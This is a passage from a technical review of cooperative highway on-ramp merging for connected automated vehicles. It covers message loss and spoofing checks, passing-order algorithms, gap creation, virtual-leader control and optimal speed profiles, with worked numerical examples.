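| Case | Time gap at merge | Fuel, ramp car | Fuel, mainline car | Acceleration, ramp car | Acceleration, mainline car |
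|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky merges, no automation | 0.60 s | 104 mL | 78 mL | 1.01 m/s² | 0.62 m/s² |
| CAV merging near a human driver | 1.77 s | 113 mL | 78 mL | 2.01 m/s² | 0.62 m/s² |
| Two CAVs, 3.5 s to identify | 1.80 s | 92 mL | 51 mL | 1.08 m/s² | 1.05 m/s² |
| Two CAVs, identified at once | 1.80 s | 87 mL | 35 mL | 0.96 m/s² | 0.67 m/s² |

The delay did not change the time gap, but it raised the pair's combined fuel use by about 17 per cent compared with instant identification. The mainline car accounted for most of the increase. For merges in the second third of the lane, where the cars had more room to adjust, the increase was about 9 per cent.

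The fuel savings over the original merges are less reliable. The model counts no fuel while a car decelerates, and it stops counting when the ramp car reaches the merge point. It therefore includes the fuel saved when a mainline car slows to make room, but not the fuel that car needs to regain speed. The simulation also assumed that identification always succeeded, so it measured the effect of waiting but not the danger of a wrong match.

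Liu and colleagues suggest clearing obstructions near the ramp or installing a roadside unit with its own sensors. The unit could detect vehicles before the ramp car does, and could broadcast messages on behalf of human-driven cars that have no radio.

### Lost and late messages

Losing a single status report does little harm, because another usually follows a tenth of a second later. Suppose M brakes at 4 m/s² just after a report and the ramp car assumes that M's speed is constant. The ramp car's estimate of M's position is off by 8 cm after 0.2 seconds, 2 m after one second without a report, and 8 m after two. Long runs of losses are therefore the main problem, and they show up as a growing difference between a car's predicted and actual positions.

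Work at the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggests that speed control can tolerate considerable packet loss. *Cooperative Merging via Online Speed Replanning* (2025) presents planners that repeatedly revise a vehicle's speed and compensate for missing packets without a model of how each vehicle responds. In a simulation using recorded vehicle-to-vehicle transmissions, the vehicles kept accurately to their target speeds and spacing, and fuel use stayed low even when many packets were missing.

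Those results concern vehicles carrying out a speed plan. Losing a message during negotiation has different effects. If M's acceptance is lost, M makes room for a ramp car that hasn't received it, which wastes a little road space. If M's cancellation is lost, the ramp car keeps heading for a gap that will not open. The regular broadcasts of reference trajectories help because M's next message would show the change. As a precaution, the ramp car could also treat a long silence from M as a cancellation.

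Most of the delay arises outside the short-range radio link, which takes only a few milliseconds in ETSI's analysis. Sensing, decision-making and security checks at both ends add to it. A coordinator in the cloud adds network delay both when it collects the data and when it sends out its decision.

Privacy protection can also interrupt an exchange. Connected vehicles change their identification numbers from time to time so that nobody can track them. If M does so halfway through a merge, it seems to the ramp car that M has been replaced by an unknown vehicle. ETSI suggests letting vehicles keep their numbers for a set time during a joint manoeuvre.

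### False positions

A faulty or malicious sender can report a car that isn't there, causing the ramp car not to use a usable gap. It is more dangerous if M reports itself 50 m further back than it really is, because a gap that is too short then looks long enough.

Connected vehicles sign their messages digitally. A signature shows that the sender holds a valid certificate and that nobody has altered the message, but the position it reports can still be wrong. ETSI therefore wants receivers to check every manoeuvre message for consistency and plausibility before they act on it, and to report misbehaviour to the security system and to the other vehicles involved. For example, if a car's reported position jumps 40 m in a tenth of a second, a receiver can calculate that the car would have to be travelling at an implausible 400 m/s.

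Other checks compare messages with sensor data and maps. The matching test from Liu and colleagues could also work here, but only once the ramp car has a clear view of the mainline. A message that matches no visible vehicle is then suspicious. A visible vehicle that sends no message is little evidence of a problem, since it may just have a human driver and no radio. The test would also miss a position falsified by only a metre or two.

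Roadside sensors could check positions earlier, but an attacker who took over the roadside unit could mislead every vehicle on the ramp at once. ETSI calls for secure permissions for any equipment that directs vehicles, and for the strongest protection where the instructions are prescriptive. These are requirements for future standards. The PAC V2X project, whose roadside units told vehicles where to drive, did not investigate security or misuse.

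## Choosing the order in which vehicles pass

The standard rule for ordering vehicles is first-in-first-out. A coordinator guides vehicles within a control zone, a stretch of road before the merge point, and adds each vehicle to a list as it enters the zone, whichever road it is on. The vehicles then pass the merge point in list order. Some versions sort by estimated arrival time at the merge point instead, which puts a fast mainline car ahead of a slow ramp car that entered the zone just before it.

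The first-come, first-served rule is popular because it needs almost no computing and never makes a vehicle give up its place to a later arrival, which seems fair. A fixed order also makes the speed planning that follows much easier. How much time the rule wastes depends largely on how much further apart two cars must stay when they come from different roads than when they come from the same road.

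### Five cars, ten orders

Suppose that, if nothing slowed them, three mainline cars (M1, M2 and M3) would reach the merge point at 0, 1.6 and 3.2 s, and two ramp cars (R1 and R2) would reach it at 0.8 and 2.4 s. The minimum headway is 1.5 s between cars from the same road and 2.0 s between cars from different roads, as in the simulations in *A Grouping Based Cooperative Driving Strategy for CAVs Merging Problems* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2018).

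In a given order, each car passes when it is due or when the required headway behind the previous car has elapsed, whichever is later. Under first-in-first-out, M1 passes at 0 s, R1 at 2.0 s, M2 at 4.0 s, R2 at 6.0 s and M3 at 8.0 s. The delays are 0, 1.2, 2.4, 3.6 and 4.8 s, for a total of 12.0 s.

No car can overtake another on its own road, so there are only ten possible orders. Four of them are worth comparing:

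| Order | Mainline delay | Ramp delay | Total delay | Longest single delay | Last car passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 R1 M2 R2 M3 (first-in-first-out) | 7.2 s | 4.8 s | 12.0 s | 4.8 s | 8.0 s |
| M1 M2 M3 R1 R2 (mainline first) | 0 s | 8.7 s | 8.7 s | 4.4 s | 6.7 s |
| M1 M2 R1 R2 M3 | 3.9 s | 5.5 s | 9.4 s | 3.9 s | 7.1 s |
| M1 R1 R2 M2 M3 | 7.7 s | 2.3 s | 10.0 s | 3.9 s | 7.0 s |

First-in-first-out does badly here because it switches between the roads four times, and each switch requires the longer headway. Sending the mainline cars first needs only one switch. If every pair of cars could keep a headway of 1.5 s, the ranking would reverse, with a total delay of 7.0 s for first-in-first-out and 7.7 s for mainline-first. The two orders give the same delay when the headway between cars from different roads is about 1.59 s, only 0.09 s longer than between cars from the same road.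 A claim that a new ordering rule beats first-in-first-out is therefore hard to judge without knowing which headways the simulation used.

The extra half second between vehicles from different lanes also limits how much traffic can get through. If the lanes strictly alternate, with vehicles 2.0 s apart, 1,800 vehicles an hour pass the merge point, compared with 2,400 for an unbroken stream from one lane with vehicles 1.5 s apart.

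The order in which vehicles pass hardly affects delay in light traffic but matters more in heavy traffic. Xu and colleagues simulated two single-lane roads with equal flows. At 360 vehicles an hour on each road, the average delay was 0.60 s under first-in-first-out and 0.57 s under the best order. At 900 vehicles an hour on each road, the maximum that strict alternation can carry, the delays were 4.2 s and 1.9 s. The top speed in these simulations was only 10 m/s, so the size of the delays may differ on a highway, but the pattern probably holds.

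A simulation at highway speeds supports the same conclusion. Chen (2025), in *Optimizing Scheduling and Trajectory Planning of Connected Automated Vehicles*, compared an optimised order with first-in-first-out when a traffic signal released ramp vehicles one at a time. With four mainline vehicles to each ramp vehicle, the two orders were the same, and total delay fell by at most 2.6 per cent. With two mainline vehicles to each ramp vehicle, total delay fell by 20 to 51 per cent at the three highest flows. Some of that reduction may come from Chen's speed planning, since the baseline planned speeds differently.

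### Ways of finding a better order

Checking ten orders is easy. Five cars could pass in 120 orders if overtaking were allowed, and the ban on overtaking reduces these to ten. For 25 cars, 12 on one road and 13 on the other, the ban reduces about 10²⁵ orders to 5.2 million. Xu and colleagues timed all 5.2 million in one such case, and first-in-first-out ranked 3,350,239th, worse than nearly two thirds of them.

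However, a full search is too slow to use on the road. In a simulation with 900 vehicles an hour on each road, the search took about nine seconds on a desktop computer, but the simulation renewed its plans every two seconds.

Grouping shortens the search by treating cars that are already close together as one. Xu and colleagues group consecutive cars whose headway is below a threshold, which starts at 1.5 s. They raise the threshold in steps of 0.1 s until no more than 12 groups remain, then search the possible orders of the groups. In the five-car example, a threshold of 1.7 s would leave one mainline group and one ramp group, reducing the orders to compare from ten to two, including the best one. Grouping misses the best order when that order would split a group. Xu and colleagues put the chance of this at 1.3 per cent for a case with four cars. At 900 vehicles an hour per road, grouping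 took 35 milliseconds and gave an average delay of 1.98 s, compared with 1.94 s for the full search.

Dynamic programming avoids the long search without fixing any groups in advance. Pei, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied it to ramps in *A Cooperative Driving Strategy for Merging at On-Ramps Based on Dynamic Programming*. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the method assigns the right of way between two roads rather than among individual cars. The next car to pass can only be the front car on the mainline or the front car on the ramp. To plan the rest, the program needs only the number of cars that have passed from each road, the road the last one came from, and the time it passed, not the full order of the earlier cars.

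Huang (2023), in *Lane-Merging and Lane-Expanding Passing-Order Decision for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, aims to get the last car through as early as possible. For that aim, let A(i, j) be the earliest time by which i mainline cars and j ramp cars can have passed with a mainline car last, and B(i, j) the same with a ramp car last. If mainline car i is due at time mᵢ, then

A(i, j) = max( mᵢ, min( A(i − 1, j) + 1.5, B(i − 1, j) + 2.0 ) ),

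and B has the mirror-image formula. The program fills in a table from small numbers of cars to large ones. In the example, the final entries are A(3, 2) = 7.0 s and B(3, 2) = 6.7 s, so the best order ends with a ramp car at 6.7 s. For the 25 cars, the table has at most 364 entries, in place of 5.2 million orders. Minimising total delay takes a little more bookkeeping, because the partial order with the least delay so far may finish later than another, and the program then has to keep both.

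Huang also gives each pair of vehicles its own waiting time, since vehicles perform differently. The formula stays the same, except that values specific to each pair replace 1.5 and 2.0.

Chen's method places the ramp cars one at a time, from front to back. For each, it tries every mainline gap that is not ahead of the previous ramp car's gap, plans the speeds of all the cars involved, and keeps the option with the least delay. On recorded arrivals from Interstate 80, this gave the same total delay as checking every order, and took 14 seconds to compute instead of 441. Chen's proof that the method always finds the best order assumes that the minimum time gap is the same for all pairs of cars. If it differs between pairs, the method can miss the best order. For example, if mainline cars are due at 0 and 1.9 s and ramp cars at 0.5 and 2.0 s, the method places the first ramp car behind both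 mainline cars, because that is the best position when the second ramp car is ignored. The second ramp car must then follow it, for a total delay of 6.8 s. Sending both ramp cars between the mainline cars would reduce the total delay to 6.6 s.

Mixed-integer programming represents the order with yes-or-no variables and uses a general-purpose solver to search for it. *Sequencing-enabled Hierarchical Cooperative CAV On-ramp Merging Control with Enhanced Stability and Feasibility* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses one variable for each possible pairing of a car with a place in the order. The solver searches for an order in which cars are already near their desired spacing and few pairs are drifting away from it, so the speed control has less to correct. The solver runs again only when a new vehicle enters the zone.

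A genetic algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best order. It represents each order as a string of zeros and ones, so 00011 might mean that three mainline vehicles pass before two ramp vehicles. It scores a set of strings, keeps the better ones, recombines them and makes random changes. *Cooperative Merging Strategy for Connected Vehicles at Highway On-Ramps* (2019) uses this method. According to Zhu and colleagues, its score combines mainline travel time with the number of ramp vehicles that merge.

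If vehicles arrive in platoons, the coordinator can order whole platoons. In *Decentralized Cooperative Merging of Platoons of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Kumaravel, Malikopoulos and Ayyagari (2020) use a method from factory scheduling, treating the merge as a machine and each platoon as a job. They estimate how long each platoon needs to reach and clear the merge, divide by a weight that is higher for mainline platoons, and send the platoon with the lowest result first. They prove that this order is best, but in the proof they add up the platoons' approach times as if each set off only after the previous one had cleared the merge. Real platoons approach at the same time, so the order may not be the best one on a road. In a 15-minute simulation, average delay was 89 per cent lower than when ramp vehicles stopped and yielded, but this comparison doesn't show whether the schedule beats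 first-in-first-out.

Cooperative games start from each vehicle's individual preferences. Zhu and colleagues describe a scheme by Hang and colleagues in which a ramp vehicle and the mainline vehicles it affects each decide whether to join a coalition, based on the weight each gives to efficiency, safety and comfort. The vehicles in each coalition then plan their lane changes and speeds for their joint benefit. The scheme handles one ramp vehicle at a time, so it is less suited to busy ramps.

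### Who bears the delay

In the five-car example, first-in-first-out is fair between the roads, with an average delay of 2.4 s on each. It is less fair to individual cars, because M3 is delayed by 4.8 s, more than either ramp car is when the whole mainline goes first.

Mainline-first has the lowest total delay and agrees with the usual law on priority, but the ramp cars bear all of the delay. It also works only because no mainline cars follow M3 in the example. A ramp car needs 4.0 s between two mainline cars to enter without delaying either. If mainline cars kept coming every 1.6 s, R1 would wait forever. Any rule that minimises delay over the cars currently in view needs some protection against such endless waits.

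Several schemes weight the delay of one road more heavily than the other. Chen tried five pairs of weights, with 300 mainline and 150 ramp vehicles arriving over 15 minutes. Raising a road's weight reduced its delay, and equal weights gave the lowest total delay. Kumaravel and colleagues favour the mainline, while Li and colleagues favour whichever road is denser. For intersections without signals, *Comparison of Cooperative Driving Strategies for CAVs at Signal-Free Intersections* (2020) identifies unfairness between lanes as a common drawback of changing the order and adds a balancing factor that trades some efficiency for fairness.

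Weights give only coarse control over how delay is shared, though. In the example, mainline-first stays the best order until ramp delay is weighted just over 1.2 times as heavily as mainline delay. The best order then becomes M1 R1 R2 M2 M3, and the mainline's delay jumps from zero to 7.7 s. No weight selects M1 M2 R1 R2 M3, which splits the delay most evenly of the three. Limiting each car's delay to 4 s does, because only two of the ten orders meet that limit and this one has the lower total delay, 0.7 s more than mainline-first. Some learned controllers set similar limits for groups of vehicles, as a later section explains.

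None of these schemes makes the cars that save time pay the cars that lose it, although the savings would be large enough to allow this. Switching from first-in-first-out to mainline-first saves the mainline cars 7.2 s and delays the ramp cars by 3.9 s.

The Interstate 80 data show the same shift on a larger scale. Chen simulated 850 vehicles with their recorded starting positions and speeds. The total delay was 562 s under first-in-first-out and 469 s under the optimised order. Mainline delay fell from 411 to 285 s, which implies that ramp delay rose from 151 to 184 s. The overall saving is about a tenth of a second per vehicle, so a road operator could reasonably decide that in this traffic it doesn't justify delaying ramp vehicles more.

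### A merge without a set order

The vehicles can also do without a list. *Energy-efficient Merging of Connected and Automated Vehicles using Control Barrier Functions* (Rajakumar Deshpande and Jankovic, 2025) computes speeds for all vehicles together, ten times a second. The computation keeps each vehicle as close as possible to its desired speed and penalises changes of speed, with larger penalties for heavier vehicles. It also limits how fast any two vehicles may approach each other (a later section explains these limits, called control barrier functions).

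An order emerges because the limit affects the two vehicles unequally. Suppose a ramp car is 90 m from the merge point, a mainline car is 100 m away, both are travelling at 22 m/s, and the roads meet at 30 degrees. The cars are approaching each other too fast, so both must slow down. Ignoring the penalty on speed changes, each car's correction is proportional to its own distance from the merge point minus the other's distance times cos 30°. This gives 3.4 for the ramp car and 22.1 for the mainline car, so the mainline car slows about six and a half times as much. The ramp car's lead then grows, which makes each further correction more uneven, until the ramp car no longer has to slow at all. The two cars slow down together for a while only if they start out almost perfectly matched.

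Computing each vehicle's speed without first listing the vehicles in order removes the need for a roadside coordinator. Each vehicle can run the same computation, and small differences in their data change the speeds only slightly. If the vehicles computed a list instead, a small difference could swap two places, and two cars might each place themselves first.

Rajakumar Deshpande and Jankovic compared the method with first-in-first-out in 500 simulations with randomly drawn starting conditions (Monte Carlo runs). Each simulation had ten vehicles on each road, with desired speeds of 20 to 25 m/s and a traffic flow of 1,100 to 1,200 vehicles an hour per road. The heaviest vehicles could weigh four times as much as the lightest.

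| Measure | Change from first-in-first-out |
|---|---|
| Time until the last vehicle passes | −4.0% (about 1.6 s) |
| Average speed | +5.8% (21 to 22.2 m/s) |
| Energy lost in braking | about −33% |
| Total energy loss | −15% (240 to 203 Wh/km) |

There were no collisions under either method. When all vehicles had the same mass, the total energy loss still fell by 14 per cent, so favouring heavy vehicles explains little of the gain. First-in-first-out did better mainly in runs with closely matched starts.

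However, the two methods differed in how they controlled the vehicles as well as in the order they chose. The new method set speeds directly, while the first-in-first-out method set acceleration, because slowdowns grew from car to car when it controlled speed. The safety rule is also permissive, since it only requires the centres of two vehicles to be 1.1 times the sum of their radii apart (6.6 m for two vehicles with radii of 3 m) and sets no minimum time gap. The energy saving looks solid within this simulation, but the 4 per cent time saving is small enough that it could disappear with a different baseline.

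### One vehicle outside the scheme

All these rules assume that vehicles report their state and follow instructions. A vehicle that does neither causes different problems under each rule.

| Rule | What it needs to know | Effect of one vehicle that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| First-in-first-out | Entry or arrival times | The vehicle takes a place that belongs to another, and later places shift |
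| Grouping | Arrival times and headways | A group may have a stranger in the middle who opens or closes the gap |
| Dynamic programming and other searches | Arrival times and the minimum headway for each pair | The best order may depend on a delay that the vehicle won't accept |
| Platoon scheduling | Each platoon's speed, length and spacing, without message errors | A car that cuts in makes the platoon's clearing time wrong |
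| Cooperative game | What each vehicle values | The vehicle can't join a coalition |
| No set order | Position, size, mass, actual speed and wanted speed | The vehicle doesn't do its share of the slowing |

Suppose a person is driving M2 and holds a steady speed. M2 then arrives at 1.6 s instead of the 4.0 s scheduled under first-in-first-out, only 0.4 s ahead of R1, which is scheduled for 2.0 s. If the coordinator detects this early, it can move M2 up the list. The order becomes M1 M2 R1 R2 M3, and the total delay falls from 12.0 to 9.4 s. If the coordinator detects it late, R1 has to brake close to the end of its lane, and the lack of warning does more harm than the lost place.

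If M3 is the human-driven car instead, the order M1 M2 R1 R2 M3 fails because M3 arrives at 3.2 s, just before R1 was due to enter. Both ramp cars then have to wait, so the cars pass in mainline-first order. A mainline-first plan can't fail this way because it requires no action from the mainline drivers. A search can also avoid this failure by ruling out every order that delays a human-driven mainline car.

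The method without a set order has no list to repair, but its corrections assume that every vehicle takes part. In the example with cars 90 and 100 m away, the mainline car was supposed to do most of the slowing. If its driver is human and doesn't slow down, the ramp car has to make up the difference. Rajakumar Deshpande and Jankovic leave human drivers to future work.

Other schemes have tried to plan around human drivers. One by Mu and colleagues, described by Zhu and colleagues, treats a CAV and the human-driven vehicles behind it as a single block. The CAV can slow the vehicles behind it by slowing down, which gives the coordinator some control over drivers it can't contact. Chen tested a harder case, in which a human driver, following a recorded lane change, cut in ahead of two mainline CAVs while a third CAV was merging from the ramp. The program replanned every half second, assuming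 each time that the driver would hold the current speed, and the merge succeeded with about 33 m to the CAVs ahead and behind. This was a single simulated case, and the driver couldn't react to the CAVs because the recording fixed every move.

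## Opening the gap and planning the speeds

In the running example, the gap is 25 m too short, and M, the mainline car behind it, can open that much space in 12.5 s by driving 2 m/s slower than the car in front. At 28 m/s, M covers 350 m in that time. This treats M's speed changes as instant. If M slows down and speeds back up at 1 m/s², the whole manoeuvre takes 14.5 s and 410 m.

A minimum-length British acceleration lane is 230 m, so M has to start slowing before it draws level with the lane. Slowing by 5 m/s would open the gap in 5 s and 125 m, but the drivers behind M would have to react to a much slower car.

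Either way, M ends up 25 m further back. If each car behind it keeps a time gap of 1.5 s (45 m), the first must drop back by 15 m and the second by 5 m, while the third is unaffected. One merge therefore slows three mainline cars, including M. If the mainline gaps were only 45 m before the merge, every car behind M would have to drop back by the full 25 m.

### Who can make room

M isn't the only car that can help.

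| Who acts | How | Time | Road covered | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower (M) | Drives 2 m/s slower | 12.5 s | 350 m | Slack in the traffic behind |
| Leader | Drives 2 m/s faster | 12.5 s | 400 m | Room ahead and a speed limit that allows 32 m/s |
| Both | Each changes speed by 2 m/s | 6.3 s | 175 m (follower), 200 m (leader) | A CAV at each end of the gap |
| M | Changes lane | About 5 s | 150 m | A gap in the next lane |
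| Ramp car | Falls back one place at 25 m/s | 12 s | 300 m | A gap of 80 m one place back |

The leader can help only a little, because moving up by 25 m leaves it 30 m behind the car in front, a time gap of just 1 s.

A lane change by M gives the most room, because it joins two gaps into one of 55 + 5 + 55 = 115 m. But M must then find a gap in the next lane, and if that lane also carries 1,800 vehicles an hour, roughly three in four gaps there are shorter than 80 m. Lane changes are therefore most useful when the inner lane has less traffic than the outer one.

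SIP-adus, a Japanese government programme on automated driving, divides merging support into stages. In the stage called Day 2, roadside sensors measure the mainline traffic and an automated ramp car adjusts its speed to reach an existing gap. In Day 3, roadside equipment also tells automated mainline cars about the ramp car, and they widen a gap for it. Day 2 is easier to start with because it works even if no mainline car is automated.

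Researchers have increasingly combined gap adjustment with lane changes, according to *Z-Merge* (2025). The paper's controller, trained in simulation, chooses accelerations, gaps and lane changes together.

### Following a virtual leader

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The same kind of control can prepare a car to merge by having it follow a virtual leader, which is a vehicle on the other road that the control system treats as if it were directly ahead in the car's lane.

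The idea dates back to at least 1976, when the US patent *Traffic merging method and means* described lane-side transmitters that send "electronic images" of the vehicles in one lane to the other. Each car keeps its distance from the images as if they were real cars, which opens the gaps. In *An algorithm for merging control of vehicles on highways* (1997), Sakaguchi, Uno and Tsugawa simulated a version that uses radio between vehicles. They tried it on mobile robots in *Inter-vehicle communications for merging control* (1999).

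Wang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation of Connected and Automated Vehicles Using Game Engine*, set out a modern version, which works as follows:

1. Each vehicle reports its position and speed to a roadside computer.
2. The computer numbers the vehicles by estimated arrival time. It sorts them again only about every five seconds, because frequent changes of order would unsettle the speed control, which updates ten times a second.
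3. Each vehicle looks up the one numbered just before it. If that vehicle is on the other road, the software projects a "ghost" of it into the vehicle's own lane, at the same distance from the merge point and with the same speed.
4. The vehicle follows the ghost with ordinary spacing control.
5. It also monitors the real car ahead. If the time to collision falls to a set limit, such as 2 s, a normal car-following controller takes over.

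The spacing control in step 4 sets the acceleration to

a = δ [ (d − d₀) + γ (v_g − v) ],

where *d* is the distance to the ghost, *d*₀ is the distance wanted, *v*_g and *v* are the speeds of the ghost and the vehicle, and the designer chooses δ and γ. A vehicle brakes if it is too close to the ghost or is catching up with it.

In the running example, the ramp car should be 35 m behind the leader, front to front, and M should be 50 m behind the ramp car. M is 60 m behind the leader, so it starts only 25 m behind the ghost. Setting δ = 0.04 and γ = 10 lets M settle without overshooting. If the ghost is moving at 30 m/s, M first brakes at 0.04 × 25 = 1 m/s², and its speed never falls more than 1.8 m/s below the traffic's. M takes 25 s and about 725 m to come within 1 m of the wanted distance, because the correction weakens as the error shrinks. This is about twice the time needed with a steady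 speed difference of 2 m/s.

A slow ramp car causes a more serious problem. If it is still travelling at 20 m/s, so is its ghost, and the formula makes M brake at 0.04 × (25 + 100) = 5 m/s², which is far too hard for a car that is only making room for another. A designer would have to limit M's braking or delay the projection until the ramp car is close to mainline speed.

In *Modeling, Design and Implementation of Longitudinal Control Algorithm for Automated Vehicle Merging*, Lu, Tan and colleagues (2000) avoided the problem by controlling the cars on the two roads differently. The ramp car continuously adjusted its speed to the mainline leader's, while a separate algorithm spread the mainline cars apart. By the time the ramp car reached the merge point, it was supposed to have the leader's speed and acceleration and be the right distance from the cars ahead and behind. Lu and colleagues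 called this a virtual platoon, since the cars drive in formation before they share a lane.

They tested it with full-size vehicles on two closed tracks in California, inserting a car between two others. On the slower track, the curves kept the cars' sensors from detecting other cars, so the cars relied on radio and magnets set one metre apart in the road. A quarter of a century later, the US government's CARMA trial left inserting a car between two others for future work.

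*Automated On-Ramp Merging System for Congested Traffic Situations* (Milanes, Godoy and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar test with three production cars at a Spanish research centre. A roadside system sent each car data about the others, and a fuzzy controller worked the throttle and brake by blending rules of thumb such as "a little too close, so brake gently". One car merged between the other two. The test was aimed at congested traffic, where speeds are low, so it is weak evidence that the method works at 30 m/s.

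Wang, Kim and colleagues compared their version with four people who each drove the ramp car in a driving simulator. With the automated system, average travel time was 7 per cent shorter, energy use was 8 per cent lower and pollutant emissions were 58 per cent lower. With only four drivers, the two smaller differences could easily be due to who was driving.

The review by Zhu and colleagues finds that virtual leaders make merging smooth and safe but do less to improve efficiency, because the method reacts to spacing errors without calculating the best speeds.

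### The cheapest speed profile

Optimal control starts from a cost and works out the speeds that minimise it. Xiao and Cassandras (2018), in *Decentralized Optimal Merging Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, use the cost

J = βT + ½ ∫₀ᵀ u(t)² dt

for a car that crosses a control zone of length *L* in time *T* with acceleration *u*(*t*). The integral stands for energy use, and the weight β sets how much effort a saved second is worth.

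Take the travel time *T* as fixed at first. A car that enters at speed *v*₀ covers the distance

L = v₀T + ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) u(t) dt.

Acceleration at time *t* therefore counts in proportion to the time left, *T* − *t*, because the car benefits from the extra speed for the rest of the trip. Since effort grows with the square of acceleration, the cheapest plan spreads the acceleration in the same proportion:

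u(t) = k (T − t).

The acceleration falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the merge point. Putting this into the distance equation gives kT³/3 = L − v₀T. The speed at the merge point is vₘ = v₀ + kT²/2, and eliminating *k* gives

T = 3L / (v₀ + 2vₘ).

It remains to choose *T*. The total cost is βT + k²T³/6, where *k* itself depends on *T*, and setting its derivative to zero gives β = k vₘ. In terms of the speeds,

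β = 2vₘ (vₘ − v₀)(v₀ + 2vₘ)² / 9L².

Suppose the zone is 400 m long, the car enters at 20 m/s and β is 1.123. The last equation then gives a merge speed of 26 m/s. The trip takes 1,200 / 72 = 16.7 s, *k* is 0.0432, and the acceleration starts at 0.0432 × 16.7 = 0.72 m/s². After half that time, the acceleration has dropped to 0.36 m/s² and the car is travelling at 24.5 m/s. A steady 0.48 m/s² would cover the same distance in the same time, but with a third more effort.

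Other weights give other trips through the same zone:

| β | Starting acceleration | Trip time | Merge speed | Effort (½∫u²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.0 s | 20 m/s | 0 |
| 0.417 | 0.33 m/s² | 18.2 s | 23 m/s | 0.33 |
| 1.123 | 0.72 m/s² | 16.7 s | 26 m/s | 1.44 |
| 2.667 | 1.33 m/s² | 15.0 s | 30 m/s | 4.44 |

Going from the third row to the fourth saves 1.7 s but triples the effort. Xiao and Cassandras use β = 2.667 in most of their examples, and it happens to bring this car exactly to the speed of traffic in the running example. With β = 1.123, the car would merge 4 m/s too slowly, because the cost function does not include the mainline speed.

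The solution also does not account for limits on speed and acceleration, the distance to the car ahead, or whether there is a gap at the merge point. Xiao and Cassandras require a distance of 1.8 s times the car's speed. They prove that no further calculation is needed to keep this distance if the car enters the zone no faster than the car ahead and far enough behind it (1.8 s, ignoring car length).

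Otherwise, the optimal trip consists of several pieces. In one example, a car enters at 27 m/s, 2.7 s after another that entered at 20 m/s. It drives freely until it reaches the minimum distance, stays at that distance for 6.5 s, and then drives freely again. Xiao, Cassandras and Belta (2020), in *Decentralized Optimal Control in Multi-lane Merging for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, report that computing the best moments to switch took 3 to 30 s for a single-lane merge. At 20 m/s, a car covers 60 to 600 m in that time, and the zone is only 400 m long.

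If the previous car in the passing order is on the other road, the distance to it matters only at the merge point, and the straight line for acceleration need not end at zero. In an example from Xiao and Cassandras, a car enters at 20 m/s and must follow one that passes the merge point at 30 m/s. With β = 2.667, the following car passes the merge point 1.7 s later at about 28 m/s, and its acceleration falls from about 1.07 m/s² at the start to just below zero at the end.

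They also simulated 600 vehicles an hour on each road and compared the results with those for simulated human drivers. With β = 2.667, the average time in the zone fell from 30.9 to 17.1 s and squared acceleration fell by more than two thirds, but fuel use rose by 31 per cent. With a higher weight on time, fuel use rose by 85 per cent. Fuel use depends on speed as well as acceleration, and the optimised cars drove faster. Minimising squared acceleration therefore does not necessarily save fuel.

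### Replanning on the way

A plan made at the entrance of the zone assumes that nothing changes in the next 16 seconds. Suppose the gap in the 400 m example will arrive one second late. If the car learns this halfway through the trip, with 212.5 m to go, it can brake at 0.56 m/s², ease off gradually and merge at 21.9 m/s. If it learns this with 100 m to go, it must brake at 3.2 m/s² and merges at 18 m/s.

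Model predictive control (MPC) replans at short intervals. Each time, the controller measures the current positions and speeds, computes the best plan for the next several seconds, and carries out only the first part of it. Each new plan corrects for errors in the last one. The calculation includes the limits on speed, acceleration and distance, so the planner doesn't have to work out in advance which of them will matter.

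A drawback of MPC is that the car must solve a new optimisation problem at every step. Xiao and colleagues consider MPC very effective when the vehicle model, the objective and the limits are simple, which usually means linear. For harder cases, they compute the unconstrained optimum and then correct the car's acceleration at each moment with control barrier functions, which the next section explains. *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) also uses barrier functions.

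The review by Zhu and colleagues describes two schemes that replan for a pair of cars. Cao and colleagues (2015) plan the ramp car and its mainline follower together, with penalties for accelerating, deviating from the desired speed and getting too close. Zhou and colleagues (2019) give each car its own optimization problem. The ramp car's problem includes penalties for missing a target position and speed at the end, which would discourage the 18 m/s merge in the example above. Neither scheme considers the cars further back, so the best plan for the pair may be poor for the traffic behind them.

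Instead of replanning, a car can work out its response to every situation beforehand. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) divides the ramp car's merge into stages and solves them by backward induction, starting with the last stage, where few choices remain, and working back to the first. At each stage, the method chooses the action that minimizes expected delay and crash risk combined. The car then already has a response if a gap closes, provided the model included that possibility.

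Tests outside simulation have been modest. For *A Cooperative Freeway Merge Assistance System using Connected Vehicles* (2018), three trained drivers followed merging advice on Interstate 26 in Tennessee. Two drove on the freeway while the third timed a ramp entry to create a conflict. The merges succeeded, but some vehicles received no advice, and the system ignored the curvature of the ramps in its distance and speed calculations. Ignoring curvature would be a problem for any planner, because the whole speed profile depends on *L*. *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) tested its controller in a real Audi A3 at Mcity, a closed test site in Michigan, with all surrounding traffic simulated. This is a safe way to test how the car responds to the controller's commands, but simulated traffic doesn't reproduce the unexpected behaviour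 of real traffic.

### More than one lane

With two mainline lanes, a car may leave the outer lane to make room, and another may move into the gap meant for the ramp car.

Xiao and colleagues study a two-lane road that joins a two-lane mainline. They mark four points where paths can meet and show that no car passes more than two of them. Each car that has a choice of exit lane takes the one with fewer cars assigned to it. A coordinator keeps a table for each exit lane, where a car can look up which other cars it has to avoid and at which points. Each car then has to solve a problem much like the single-lane one.

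A mainline car that is due to change lanes should do so as late as possible, because it doesn't have to keep a safe distance from its new leader until it moves over. If the car ahead is about to hold it up, however, it should change lanes at that point.

*HCOMC* (2025) covers a two-lane highway in mixed traffic and considers six vehicles for each merge: the ramp car, the outer-lane car that makes room for it, the cars ahead of and behind that outer-lane car, and the two nearest cars in the inner lane. The inner-lane cars determine whether the car making room can move over or has to slow down.

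### One large gap for a batch of ramp vehicles

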